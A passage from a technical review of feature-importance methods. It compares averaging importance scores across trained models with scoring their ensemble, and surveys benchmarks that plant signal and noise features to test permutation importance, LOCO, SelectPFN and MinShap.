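| 2·X4 + X2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Average of the two scores | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Score of the ensemble | 2 | 2 | 2 |

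Averaging the scores ranks X1 and X4 above X2, while scoring the ensemble gives a three-way tie. The results differ because, with squared error, each score here is twice the square of a coefficient. Coefficients of 2 and 0 have an average square of 2, but the square of their average is 1.

The summaries don't always differ. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for any linear model, which in difference form is

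importance = 2·b·(covariance of the feature with the outcome − sum over the other features of coefficient × covariance with the feature).

If the features are independent, the sum is zero and the score is proportional to b. Two models with coefficients of 1.94 and 2.10 on X1 score 7.76 and 8.40, an average of 8.08. Their ensemble has a coefficient of 2.02 and also scores 8.08. If the features are correlated, the formula contains products of coefficients. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, so the models' average score generally differs from the ensemble's score.

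Random forests are ensembles, so developers of forest software have to make this choice. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions of permutation importance in four packages that each had about half a million users in 2020. Some packages score each tree on its out-of-bag rows and average the scores. The scikit-learn library shuffles a test set once and scores the whole forest. A third version shuffles separately for each tree, averages the trees' predictions and then computes the error. With enough trees, the effects of the shuffled values average out, so the forest loses the feature's information without adding wrong values to its predictions. In the running example, X1 would score 8 under the first two definitions and 4 under the third.

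Bénard and colleagues prove that the first two definitions approach the same value as the training table grows, because each tree then approaches the best prediction function and the trees' predictions converge. With a few hundred rows, the trees' predictions still differ, so the choice of definition matters.

### The case for averaging scores

Averaging importance scores is the natural summary for questions about the learner, because learner-level importance is an average over retrained models. Burk and colleagues' software computes it this way.

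Donnelly, Katta and colleagues developed a more ambitious version in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*. They aim to measure importance in the data, and they keep the whole distribution of scores instead of only its average. They were motivated by the fact that even the Rashomon set of near-optimal models changes from sample to sample. Across 500 bootstrap samples from one artificial table of 124 rows, the size of the set varied from as few as ten models to more than ten thousand. In one sample, reliance on the feature X2 ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not need it. In another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

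Their method has four steps.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the table.
2. Find the whole Rashomon set for that sample and score the feature in every model.
3. For each possible score k, record the share of models that score k or less.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

Each bootstrap sample counts equally, however many models its Rashomon set contains. For any k, the result is the chance that a good model from a random resample has a reliance of at most k on the feature.

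The distribution of a feature's importance scores across models can reveal disagreement that the mean doesn't show. In the exact-copy example, X1 has an average score of 4, but half of the models don't use it. An independent feature with a coefficient of 1.41 in every model would also average 4, though every model would use it. In *CASHomon Sets*, models scored the "priors..0" feature near zero or near one, so an average of 0.5 would describe almost none of them.

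Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated processes. It separated all the signal features from the noise features, but so did four simpler methods, including permutation importance for a random forest, once the researchers took medians over 500 bootstrap samples. The methods differed more in their intervals. The researchers built an interval for each feature from one training table and checked whether it contained the true formula's reliance on that feature in 500 new tables. Their intervals contained it 95% of the time, while each competing method had at least one feature whose interval almost always missed it. Wide intervals pass this test more easily, so the result is better evidence that the method represents uncertainty well than that it ranks features precisely.

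They then applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells, predicting whether each cell had a high viral load from 100 measurements. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier study had linked to HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% chance that a good model relied on it at all. But the range of reliance over the Rashomon set included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so it didn't show whether the gene mattered. The cells came from only two donors, so resampling them can't show how much the answer would change with other people.

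Drawing conclusions about the data from the distribution also depends on the strong assumption that models with nearly the same loss as the true model also have similar importance scores. This fails when X4 is an exact copy of X1, because the model 2·X4 + X2 predicts as well as the true formula but gives X1 a score of zero.

Computing the distribution requires the full Rashomon set, which in 2023 could be computed only for decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. Most analysts instead average over the models they have trained. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) objects that published gene lists often come from averages or selection counts over whichever good models the analyst fitted. If nine runs out of ten return 2·X1 + X2 and one returns 2·X4 + X2, X1 averages 7.2 and X4 averages 0.8. Other training settings could reverse those figures without changing the accuracy.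 Within one class of models, a moderately large set may still be enough. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, rankings from the best 100 trees had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with rankings from 10,000 trees on 17 datasets, while rankings from the single best tree reached that level on five.

### The case for scoring the ensemble

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues take the opposite view in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*. They argue that averaging scores smooths out random variation but keeps the errors that the individual models make on average. They split a model's excess error, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible function, into three parts.

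| Part of the excess error | Cause | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | No model in the class can express the true pattern | A linear model cannot learn the product A·B | A more flexible class of models |
| Estimation | The training table is finite | 50 rows give X1 a coefficient of 1.94 instead of 2 | More rows, or averaging models trained on bootstrap samples (bagging) |
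| Optimisation | Training makes random choices | A new seed leads a neural network to different weights | Averaging models trained with different seeds (voting) |

Averaging predictions reduces the error because the models' mistakes partly offset one another. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) gives the identity for squared error, which goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1995:

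ensemble's error = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the ensemble.

Suppose the outcome is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble predicts 11, and each model is 3 away from that, so the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 3² = 1. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this identity to many other losses. If the models agree, the subtracted term is zero and the ensemble does no better than its members. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that this can happen when averaging models from a Rashomon set, because some of them may be nearly identical.

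As in Zhao and Williamson's comparison, the error in a LOCO score is the reduced model's excess error minus the full model's, plus noise from the finite test set. Paillard and colleagues conclude that scoring the ensemble multiplies the error of the averaged scores by

r + (1 − r)/B,

where r is the correlation between the outputs of any two members. This is the usual formula for the variance of an average. If each output has variance v, the B variances and the B·(B − 1) covariances of r·v add up to B·v + B·(B − 1)·r·v, and dividing by B² gives v times the factor. The table gives some values.

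| Correlation r | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.901 |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models removes 45% of the error, and averaging 100 removes 49.5%. Making the models more varied therefore helps more than adding models.

### Checking the factor

The factor compares the ensemble with its own members, which may be worse than a model the analyst could have trained directly. In the running example, suppose the analyst fits least squares to 50 rows. The true LOCO score of X1 is 4. When trained on all 50 rows, the full model has an excess error of about 0.06 and the model without X1 about 0.20, so the estimated score averages about 4.14. A least-squares model trained on a bootstrap sample has about twice the excess error, and two such models have an output correlation of about 0.5. The average score of ten of them is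 therefore about 4.28, and the ensemble's score is about 4.15. Scoring the ensemble cuts the error in the score from about 0.28 to 0.15, as the factor predicts, but one model trained on all 50 rows has an error of about 0.14. Bagging helps more with learners whose predictions change a lot from sample to sample, such as deep decision trees.

The proof also requires the full and reduced models to have the same correlation r and the same systematic error, which averaging can't remove. Suppose instead that systematic error adds 0.10 to the LOCO score and variance adds 0.14. The ensemble shrinks only the variance part, to 0.077, so the total error falls from 0.24 to 0.177, a factor of 0.74 rather than 0.55. If the systematic part were −0.14, the two errors would cancel in the averaged scores, and the ensemble's score would be less accurate, with an error of −0.063. The last line of the published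 proof also has a misprint, with a 1 where the first r belongs, but the line before it supports the correct factor.

### Simulations and blood proteins

Paillard and colleagues tested the theory on three simulated datasets with 20 features each. In the first, known as Friedman 1, the features are independent and the outcome is

Y = 10·sin(π·X0·X1) + 20·(X2 − 0.5)² + 10·X3 + 5·X4 + random error.

The other 15 features are noise. The G-function multiplies one term per feature, and most of the terms have almost no influence. The Ishigami function combines three features using sines and a fourth power. In both, the features have a correlation of 0.3. The random error had as much variance as the signal in every dataset. Neural networks and random forests were trained with 100 seeds, and the correct importance was taken from a sample of 100,000 rows.

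Scoring the ensemble gave more accurate LOCO scores than averaging the individual models' scores, and it separated signal from noise features better. The same held for SAGE, which averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. The advantage was larger with bagging than with voting. Under voting, it was larger for neural networks than for forests, which fits the greater sensitivity of networks to their starting weights. Averaged scores sometimes varied less from one simulated table to the next, but their systematic error made them less accurate overall.

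The advantage also appeared with 100 features and in gene data from 572 breast cancer patients. In the gene data, the researchers scrambled 40 of 50 genes and left ten known cancer genes intact, and the ensemble's ranking recovered those ten sooner. With TabICL, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, the ensemble's scores were more accurate, but both summaries separated signal from noise almost perfectly.

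The largest application used 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a health database, to predict body mass index from blood proteins. The researchers kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual associations out of 2,922 and trained ten boosted-tree models on bootstrap samples. The ensemble explained 62% of the variation in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for its members. The averaged scores and the ensemble's own scores both ranked well-known markers of body fat highly, including leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. The ensemble's scores were also clearly above zero for IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins connected with insulin, while the averaged scores for additional proteins like these had error bars that mostly overlapped zero.

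Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so biological plausibility is the only check. The comparison may also favor the ensemble, because any badly tuned models would make the averaged scores worse. The theory assumes models that differ only by chance, but these ten had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1.

### Why permutation importance gains so little

When Paillard and colleagues repeated the three simulations with permutation importance, the ensembles again predicted much better than their members, but the importance scores hardly improved. LOCO subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, each with its own excess error, while permutation importance runs one model on both the original and the shuffled rows.

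We can write the fitted model as the best function plus a mistake, d. The squared errors on the shuffled and original rows both contain d², so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining error is proportional to d. The average of the members' mistakes is exactly the ensemble's mistake, so averaging the members' importance scores gives the same error as explaining the ensemble. Conditional permutation importance behaves the same way. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes between a reference input and the actual one, involves no squaring, so the two summaries are identical.

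The d² terms cancel fully only if the model's mistakes are as large on shuffled rows as on real ones. That is true for independent features, and nearly true at the correlation of 0.3 in the simulations. The analysis also assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, but that assumption doesn't make the mistakes equally large.

The cancellation fails in the 50-row example where X4 has a correlation of 0.99 with X1 but does not appear in the formula. The fitted model's excess error averages about 0.08 on real rows, where its mistakes on X1 and X4 offset each other, and about 2.05 on rows with X4 shuffled. Averaged over many tables, X4 therefore scores about 2, as much as X2. An ensemble of ten models, each trained on its own table, would give X4 an average score of about 0.2. Training the models on bootstrap samples of one table would lower the score less, because they would share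 that table's sampling noise. The finding that ensembling barely matters for permutation importance is well supported for weakly correlated features, but it shouldn't be extended to features that are nearly copies of each other.

### When only one member is in use

When only one model is deployed, the ensemble's scores and the averaged scores can both misrepresent it. Suppose a hospital trains ten models and deploys 2·X1 + X2 from the first example. That model's permutation score is 8 for X1 and 0 for X4. The ensemble's score is 2 for both features, and the averaged score is 4 for both. An auditor who relied on either summary would wrongly report that the deployed model uses X4.

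Picking one near-optimal model to explain is also risky because, as *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) points out, the choice decides which explanation people receive, with no loss of accuracy. The paper proposes finding the feature that the largest share of near-optimal models treat as important, then reporting the share of models that don't. This measure can warn an auditor that a deployed model's explanation is one of many, but the auditor still has to compute importance scores for the deployed model itself. A hospital that wants the ensemble's score to apply to its patients has to deploy the ensemble and run all ten models for every prediction.

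## What tests with planted signal and noise features have found

Researchers can use simulated data to check whether a method picked the right features, because they write the formula for the outcome and know which columns play no part in it. They can rarely check this with real data, where the right features are unknown.

### How such a test works

A typical test follows these steps.

1. Choose how the features are distributed and how strongly they correlate.
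2. Write a formula for the outcome that uses a few of them, the signal features.
3. Add noise features that are not in the formula.
4. Set the number of rows and the size of the random error.
5. Draw a table, train a model, score the features and compare the scores with the formula.
6. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Researchers often describe the size of the error by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the formula's value divided by the variance of the error. In the running example, 2·X1 + X2 has variance 5 and the error has variance 1, so the ratio is 5.

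The number of noise features can matter as much as the error. In a table of 50 rows, every noise feature has some accidental correlation with the outcome. Among 20 independent noise features, the largest of these correlations is typically about 0.30, below the true correlation of 0.41 between X2 and the outcome. Among 2,000, it is about 0.49, so some noise feature will often correlate more strongly with the outcome than X2 does.

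As an example of the scoring, suppose a table has ten features, three of them signals, and a method ranks the signals first, third and sixth. Let p be the number of signals.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signals in the top p | 2 of the 3 signals are in the top 3 | 0.67 |
| Share of signals in the top 2p | 3 of the 3 signals are in the top 6 | 1.00 |
| ROC-AUC | share of signal–noise pairs in which the signal ranks higher, 17/21 | 0.81 |
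| PR-AUC | average, over the signals, of the share of signals down to that rank, (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 | 0.72 |

Adding 990 noise features to the table, all ranked below these ten, would raise ROC-AUC to 0.999 and leave PR-AUC at 0.72. PR-AUC is therefore more informative when signals are rare.

These four measures grade a ranking. Other measures grade a chosen set. If the selection rule takes the top four features, the set contains two signals and two noise features. The false discovery proportion is 0.5, the power is 0.67, and

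F1 = 2 × signals chosen / (features chosen + signals in the table) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

If the rule picks exactly as many features as there are signals, F1 equals the share of signals in the top p.

### Twenty methods on five simulated tasks

*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, December 2024) compared 20 methods on five classification tasks, each with 1,000 rows.

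| Task | Signals | Rows in the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| RING | 2 | the point (X0, X1) lies in a ring-shaped band |
| XOR | 2 | exactly one of X0 and X1 is above 0.5 |
| RING+XOR | 4 | either condition holds, each on its own pair of features |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 6 | either condition holds, or two further features have a large enough sum, with some random error |
| DAG | 7 or 81 | a simulated network of causes, in which 7 features cause the outcome and another 74 are related to it only indirectly |

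In the first four tasks, every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise features are independent of everything else. In an earlier version of the study, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) explained that the signal and noise features had the same variance, so no method could separate them by their spread. The researchers began with tables containing only signal features, then added noise features until the table had 2,048 features in total.

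The table below gives the percentage of signals in the top p, averaged over all data table sizes. For DAG, only the seven causal features count. TreeSHAP computes SHAP scores for a forest, and mRMR selects features that share much information with the outcome and little with each other. LassoNet is a neural network with a penalty that removes features. The last row is the expected result of a random order, which is well above zero because the smallest data tables have few decoys or none.

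| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, impurity scores | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| TreeSHAP | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Feature permutation | 30.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 11.9 |
| Random order | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 | – |

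The comparison that makes permutation importance look weak changes both the model and the importance measure. Passemiers and colleagues permuted the inputs of a small neural network, while the forest's ranking came from its own impurity scores. They applied nine other importance measures to the same kind of network, and all ten scored between 29.5% and 34.1% on RING and between 55.3% and 57.6% on XOR. On RING, the network predicted little better than chance once the table had more than 32 features, and no measure of reliance can find a signal that the model doesn't use. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about small networks than about permutation importance, which the researchers did not try on the forest.

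The first four tasks also favoured the impurity scores. These scores are known to be biased towards features with many distinct values, but every feature in those tasks has the same distribution.

### Why forests find the ring and networks get lost

Forests do well on RING because each signal is informative by itself. Rows with X0 close to 0 are never positive, while about 80% of rows with X0 near 0.26 and about 46% of those with X0 near 0.5 are. A single cut on X0 therefore gives groups with different class mixtures, and trees choose cuts by that difference. On XOR, any such cut leaves both groups with the same mixture, the same problem trees had with the product A·B. Mutual information, computed one column at a time, found 92.6% of the signals on RING and 18.2% on XOR, which is exactly the figure for random selection.

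A neural network can represent XOR easily, but it can also memorise noise. The network in the benchmark has 16 weights for each feature and 305 other parameters, so with 64 features it has 1,329 parameters for 1,000 rows. When Passemiers and colleagues trained it on tables containing only decoys, 64 features were enough for it to fit the meaningless labels perfectly. Even after twelve hours of automatic tuning per dataset, networks trained with many decoys reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR, where random guessing gives 0.5.

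LassoNet was less prone to memorising because it uses cross-validation to choose how many features to keep. On XOR, it ranked the two signal features highest in every table with up to 512 features. Its average across the 11 tables was 81.8%, or 9/11, so it must have found neither signal in the two larger tables.

Training can also fail to find the pattern. Guo and Barbu (2020), in *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, trained networks on XOR-type data with three, four or five signals and counted how many random starts they needed, on average, to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on the training rows. With 3,000 rows, this number grew faster than exponentially as they added irrelevant features, and they judged training impractical with hundreds of these. If one start in 50 succeeds, an analyst who trains with 20 seeds has about a two-thirds chance of never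 getting a network that uses the signals. In that case, the signals' selection rates will look like those of decoys.

Every method did poorly on DAG. On average, permutation importance put 11.9% of the causal features (fewer than one) in the top seven, and TreeSHAP put 28.6% (two) there. Confusing causes with correlates does not fully explain these low scores. Importance scores reflect how useful a feature is for prediction, so they can be high for a feature that is only indirectly related to the outcome. But when the researchers counted all 81 related features as correct, permutation importance scored only 9.3% and TreeSHAP 13.4%.

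All these figures are averages over the six folds of a cross-validation. Any two training sets share 80% of their rows, so the averages are weak evidence of how much the rankings would change on a new table.

Passemiers and colleagues also tested the methods on 11 real datasets. They trained a forest on the features each method chose and ranked the methods by the forest's accuracy. The forest's own importance scores had the best average rank, 6.3, while permutation importance averaged 11.4. Measuring accuracy with a forest may favour features chosen by a forest, and the methods were almost tied on most of these datasets.

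### Harder kinds of noise feature

The decoys in the first four tasks were independent random columns. These are the easiest kind to reject, because they contain no information about the outcome and can't stand in for another feature. With a large enough sample, even a method that checks one column at a time can reject them. The correlated decoy in the running example is harder to reject.

*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of extra feature on 12 real datasets. Random features are columns of normally distributed noise. Corrupted features are copies of original columns with noise added. Second-order features are products of two original columns, like the ones data scientists often create by hand. All the feature selection methods ranked random features among the most important less often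 than corrupted or second-order ones, and the methods agreed with one another most when the extra features were random.

It is not clear whether a method should select corrupted or second-order features, because a noisy copy is still informative and a product may be more useful than the columns it came from. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore used each method to select as many features as the original dataset had, trained a new neural network on them and measured its accuracy. The table gives each method's average rank among the nine methods when 75% of the columns were extra, where 1 is best. Deep Lasso, their own method, penalises a network during training if its loss is sensitive to small changes in many inputs.

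| Selection method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (train on all columns) | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| One-feature statistical test | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

The one-feature test was among the best methods against random columns and among the worst against the other two kinds. Selection could also reduce accuracy. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, a network trained on all the columns, including the products, was 96.9% accurate, while one trained on the columns that the one-feature test kept was 48.8% accurate.

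If two columns are exact copies, a feature set with the wrong copy gets the same accuracy grade as one with the right copy. The benchmark also didn't include permutation importance, so its results don't show how that method handles noisy copies.

### Networks trained to select features

The 2024 findings on neural networks are already out of date. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a network trained once, usually on a very large number of simulated tables, that can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) applies the same idea to feature selection. Because the training tables are simulated, the correct features are known for each one, and the network learns to estimate the probability that each feature is in the formula. For a new table, SelectPFN returns these probabilities in about 0.04 seconds and selects every feature with a probability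 above one half.

Luo tested it in October 2026 on 7,200 simulated datasets from four formulas that were not part of its training.

- A: Friedman 1, the formula with five signals that Paillard and colleagues also used
- B: a sum of five curves, one per signal
- C: x1·x2 + sin(x3·x4), plus x6 whenever x5 is above zero
- D: a small random neural network with eight inputs

The data tables had 100 or 300 rows, between 50 and 500 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.8 between neighbouring features, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 or 5. The results table gives averages over all the data tables, except for TabPFN, which Luo ran on 1,440 of them. BART is an ensemble of trees fitted by Bayesian methods, and MCP is a variant of the lasso that penalises large coefficients less.

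| Method | PR-AUC | Share of signals found | False discovery proportion | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectPFN, larger version | 0.771 | 0.633 | 0.070 | 21.5% |
| TabPFN with permutation importance | 0.603 | – | – | – |
| LassoNet | 0.543 | 0.573 | 0.628 | 0.0% |
| BART | 0.538 | 0.835 | 0.916 | 0.0% |
| Lasso | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.648 | 0.0% |
| MCP | 0.509 | 0.451 | 0.375 | 0.0% |
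| Sparse Bayesian neural network | 0.358 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.0% |

Permutation importance did much better in the SelectPFN comparison than in the 2024 benchmark. SelectPFN's PR-AUC was 0.164 higher than that of TabPFN with permutation importance on the datasets they shared, and 0.228 higher than LassoNet's on the full set. Shuffling the inputs of a strong model seems to rank features better than LassoNet does, the reverse of their order in all five tasks of Passemiers and colleagues. The most likely reason is the better model, though the tasks also differ.

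The false discovery proportions are harder to compare because they depend on each method's selection rule as well as its scores. On a further 2,400 tables with only 20 features, BART found every signal but had a false discovery proportion of 0.70. Its rule had selected every feature, and the four formulas have six signals on average, so an average of 14 of the 20 features were noise. BART's ranking was still reasonable, with a PR-AUC of 0.736. The sparse Bayesian network has the lowest false discovery proportion in the table because it selects almost no features.

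The features SelectPFN can find depend on its training data. In formula C, x3 and x4 matter only through their product. With 800 rows, the smaller version of SelectPFN selected them in 36% of datasets, but a version never trained on such pure interactions selected them in 6%. Luo then trained models that differed only in how often these interactions appeared in their training tables. With 800 rows and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, raising that frequency from 0 to 30% increased the detection rate from 1% to 82%, without increasing the number of noise features selected.

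When Luo applied the four formulas to columns from four real datasets instead of simulated ones, the larger SelectPFN's false discovery proportion rose from 0.07 to 0.23. The competitors' were between 0.74 and 0.92. The real columns were strongly correlated, so a wrong feature was often a close substitute for the right one.

Luo also tested the methods on real outcomes. Nobody knows which real columns matter, so Luo added an equal number of scrambled columns, which are certain to be useless. SelectPFN chose 2.0 features on average, and 11% of them were scrambled. The lasso chose 18.9, of which 39% were scrambled, and BART chose 142, half of them scrambled, as random picking would give. These percentages may understate the false selections, since some of the real columns could also be useless. With its short lists, SelectPFN had a prediction error about 30% higher than that of TabPFN with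 all the columns, while the lasso's was about 22% higher. Most of the gap came from a dataset of meat samples in which many correlated measurements each carry a little of the signal.

### One formula with several right answers

The idea of a known answer is less simple than it looks. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which Z and W are independent and the outcome is

Y = Z·W + random error.

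A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z that is correlated with it but doesn't enter the formula. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and each feature has variance 1. The table gives each feature's importance under squared error. The first four rows are the definitions of importance, and the last row is the ordinary permutation score of the best prediction function, Z·W.

| Definition of importance | Z | W | Q |
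|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: the best prediction function needs the feature | yes | yes | no |
| Marginal: what the feature predicts alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional: what it adds to all the others | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley: its average contribution over every order | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Q gets Shapley credit in only one of the six feature orders. When W comes first and Q second, Q stands in for the missing Z and accounts for 0.81 of the outcome's variance, so its Shapley value is 0.81/6, or 0.135. A benchmark that labels Q a noise feature would count its selection as a false discovery, although a positive score for Q is correct under the Shapley definition. Permutation importance ranks Z and W equally, while the conditional measure scores W much higher because Q can partly replace Z. A test that credits only the features in the formula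 therefore assumes one definition of importance.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore used a separate answer key for each definition. They simulated 48 scenarios 50 times each, with 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 features. The tables contained signals, independent noise features, proxies like Q, and redundant pairs whose average enters the formula. The formulas were linear, linear with a threshold, curved, or made up only of products. They paired each definition with a matching estimator, such as LOCO for conditional importance, and selected as many features as were truly important. They did not test permutation importance.

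The tests compared two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and elastic net, a penalised linear model. The table gives a sample of the results. Its last row covers a single combination of settings (1,000 rows of data, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9), and the boosted-tree figure in that row is the average of the three kinds.

| Importance, formula and measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
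|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, curved: F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 |
| Shapley, curved: rank correlation with the true scores | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 |
| Conditional, products: error in relative size (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044 to 0.058 |
| Conditional, products, hardest correlation: F1 | about 0.67 | about 0.57 | 0.75 |

The foundation models were clearly better than the trees at marginal importance and about equal to them at Shapley importance. They predicted the outcome more accurately than every kind of boosted tree for all four types of formula, yet in the last row they were worse at finding the right features, so better predictions don't guarantee a better selection. When the formula contained only products, which elastic net can't represent, elastic net had an average F1 of 0.365 with LOCO, compared with about 0.35 for picking features at random.

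Part of the lead in marginal importance may come from the test's design. To save computation, the researchers tuned the boosted trees once on all the features and reused those settings for models trained on a single feature. They note that these settings can make a one-feature model overfit.

### Stable sets and correct sets

When the relevant features are planted, researchers can also check whether methods that select the same features every time select the right ones. Zheng and Raskutti propose MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest contribution over many orders of adding features, whereas the Shapley value averages the contributions. In their chain of three features, where only X3 influences the outcome directly, the smallest contributions of X1, X2 and X3 are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X3.

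The tests of MinShap used four formulas with 20 features, of which eight to ten were signals. Each formula generated 100 datasets of 3,000 rows, and the learner was XGBoost. MinShap had higher accuracy and F1 than LOCO, the lasso and the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which tests whether the part of a feature that the other features can't predict is correlated with the part of the outcome that they can't predict. The next table gives selection stability, measured by the average Jaccard overlap of the chosen sets. The last column applies stability selection to LOCO, with a threshold of 0.8.

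| Formula | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso | LOCO with stability selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear, with two products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Curves and products | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Products switched on by other features | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Yes/no-style outcome | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The lasso chose the same features in all 100 tables for two of the formulas, but its accuracy was low for both because a linear model can't use the signals it missed. LOCO tended to add noise features that changed from table to table. Stability selection removed most of them and improved LOCO's accuracy considerably. MinShap performed about as well as LOCO with stability selection on three formulas and better on the one with curves and products, and it ran much faster.

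MinShap assumes that a feature with nothing to add to a small set of features also has nothing to add to a larger one. Pure interactions break this assumption. In Y = Z·W plus error, neither Z nor W adds anything when it comes first in the order. Both have a smallest contribution of 0, so MinShap would reject the only two features that matter. In the first and third formulas, the multiplied features are either correlated or also matter in some other way, so each is informative by itself. MinShap's good results on those formulas are therefore weak evidence of how it handles pure interactions.

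### What the tests take for granted

Most of these tests use the true number of signals to set how many features to keep. Passemiers and colleagues and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen both do this, and Cherepanova and colleagues keep as many features as there were original columns. An analyst with real data doesn't know how many features are signals. Keeping five features from a table with two signals gives a false discovery proportion of at least 0.6, however good the ranking is. SelectPFN selects features without being given the number to keep, and even with a PR-AUC of 0.771 it chose exactly the right set in only about one dataset in five.

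Simulated signals also tend to be few and strong. Luo's main tests have five to eight signals in tables of up to 500 features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen set every coefficient to 1 and the signal-to-noise ratio to 4. All their features follow bell curves, and they gave their Shapley estimator the features' true distribution, which an analyst would have to estimate. Real tables have skewed columns, missing values, categories and many weak effects.

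An average over scenarios also depends on which scenarios the researchers include. The smaller SelectPFN had a PR-AUC of 0.754 over all four formulas but 0.609 on formula C, so it would have scored lower on a benchmark with more interactions. This choice matters because researchers often design the tests of their own methods. Luo, Zheng and Raskutti and Cherepanova and colleagues all found that their own method did best overall or on the hardest tasks.

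Few of the tests measure what repeated training adds. One that does is the simulation in *RoSHAP*, where repeated training brought the strongest signal to the top of the ranking. Passemiers and colleagues suggest that averaging over bootstrap samples might make the networks' scores more reliable, but they did not try it because of the computation involved. None of the benchmarks in this section combines permutation importance with selection rates over repeated trials, so the evidence for that combination has to come from tests of its two parts.
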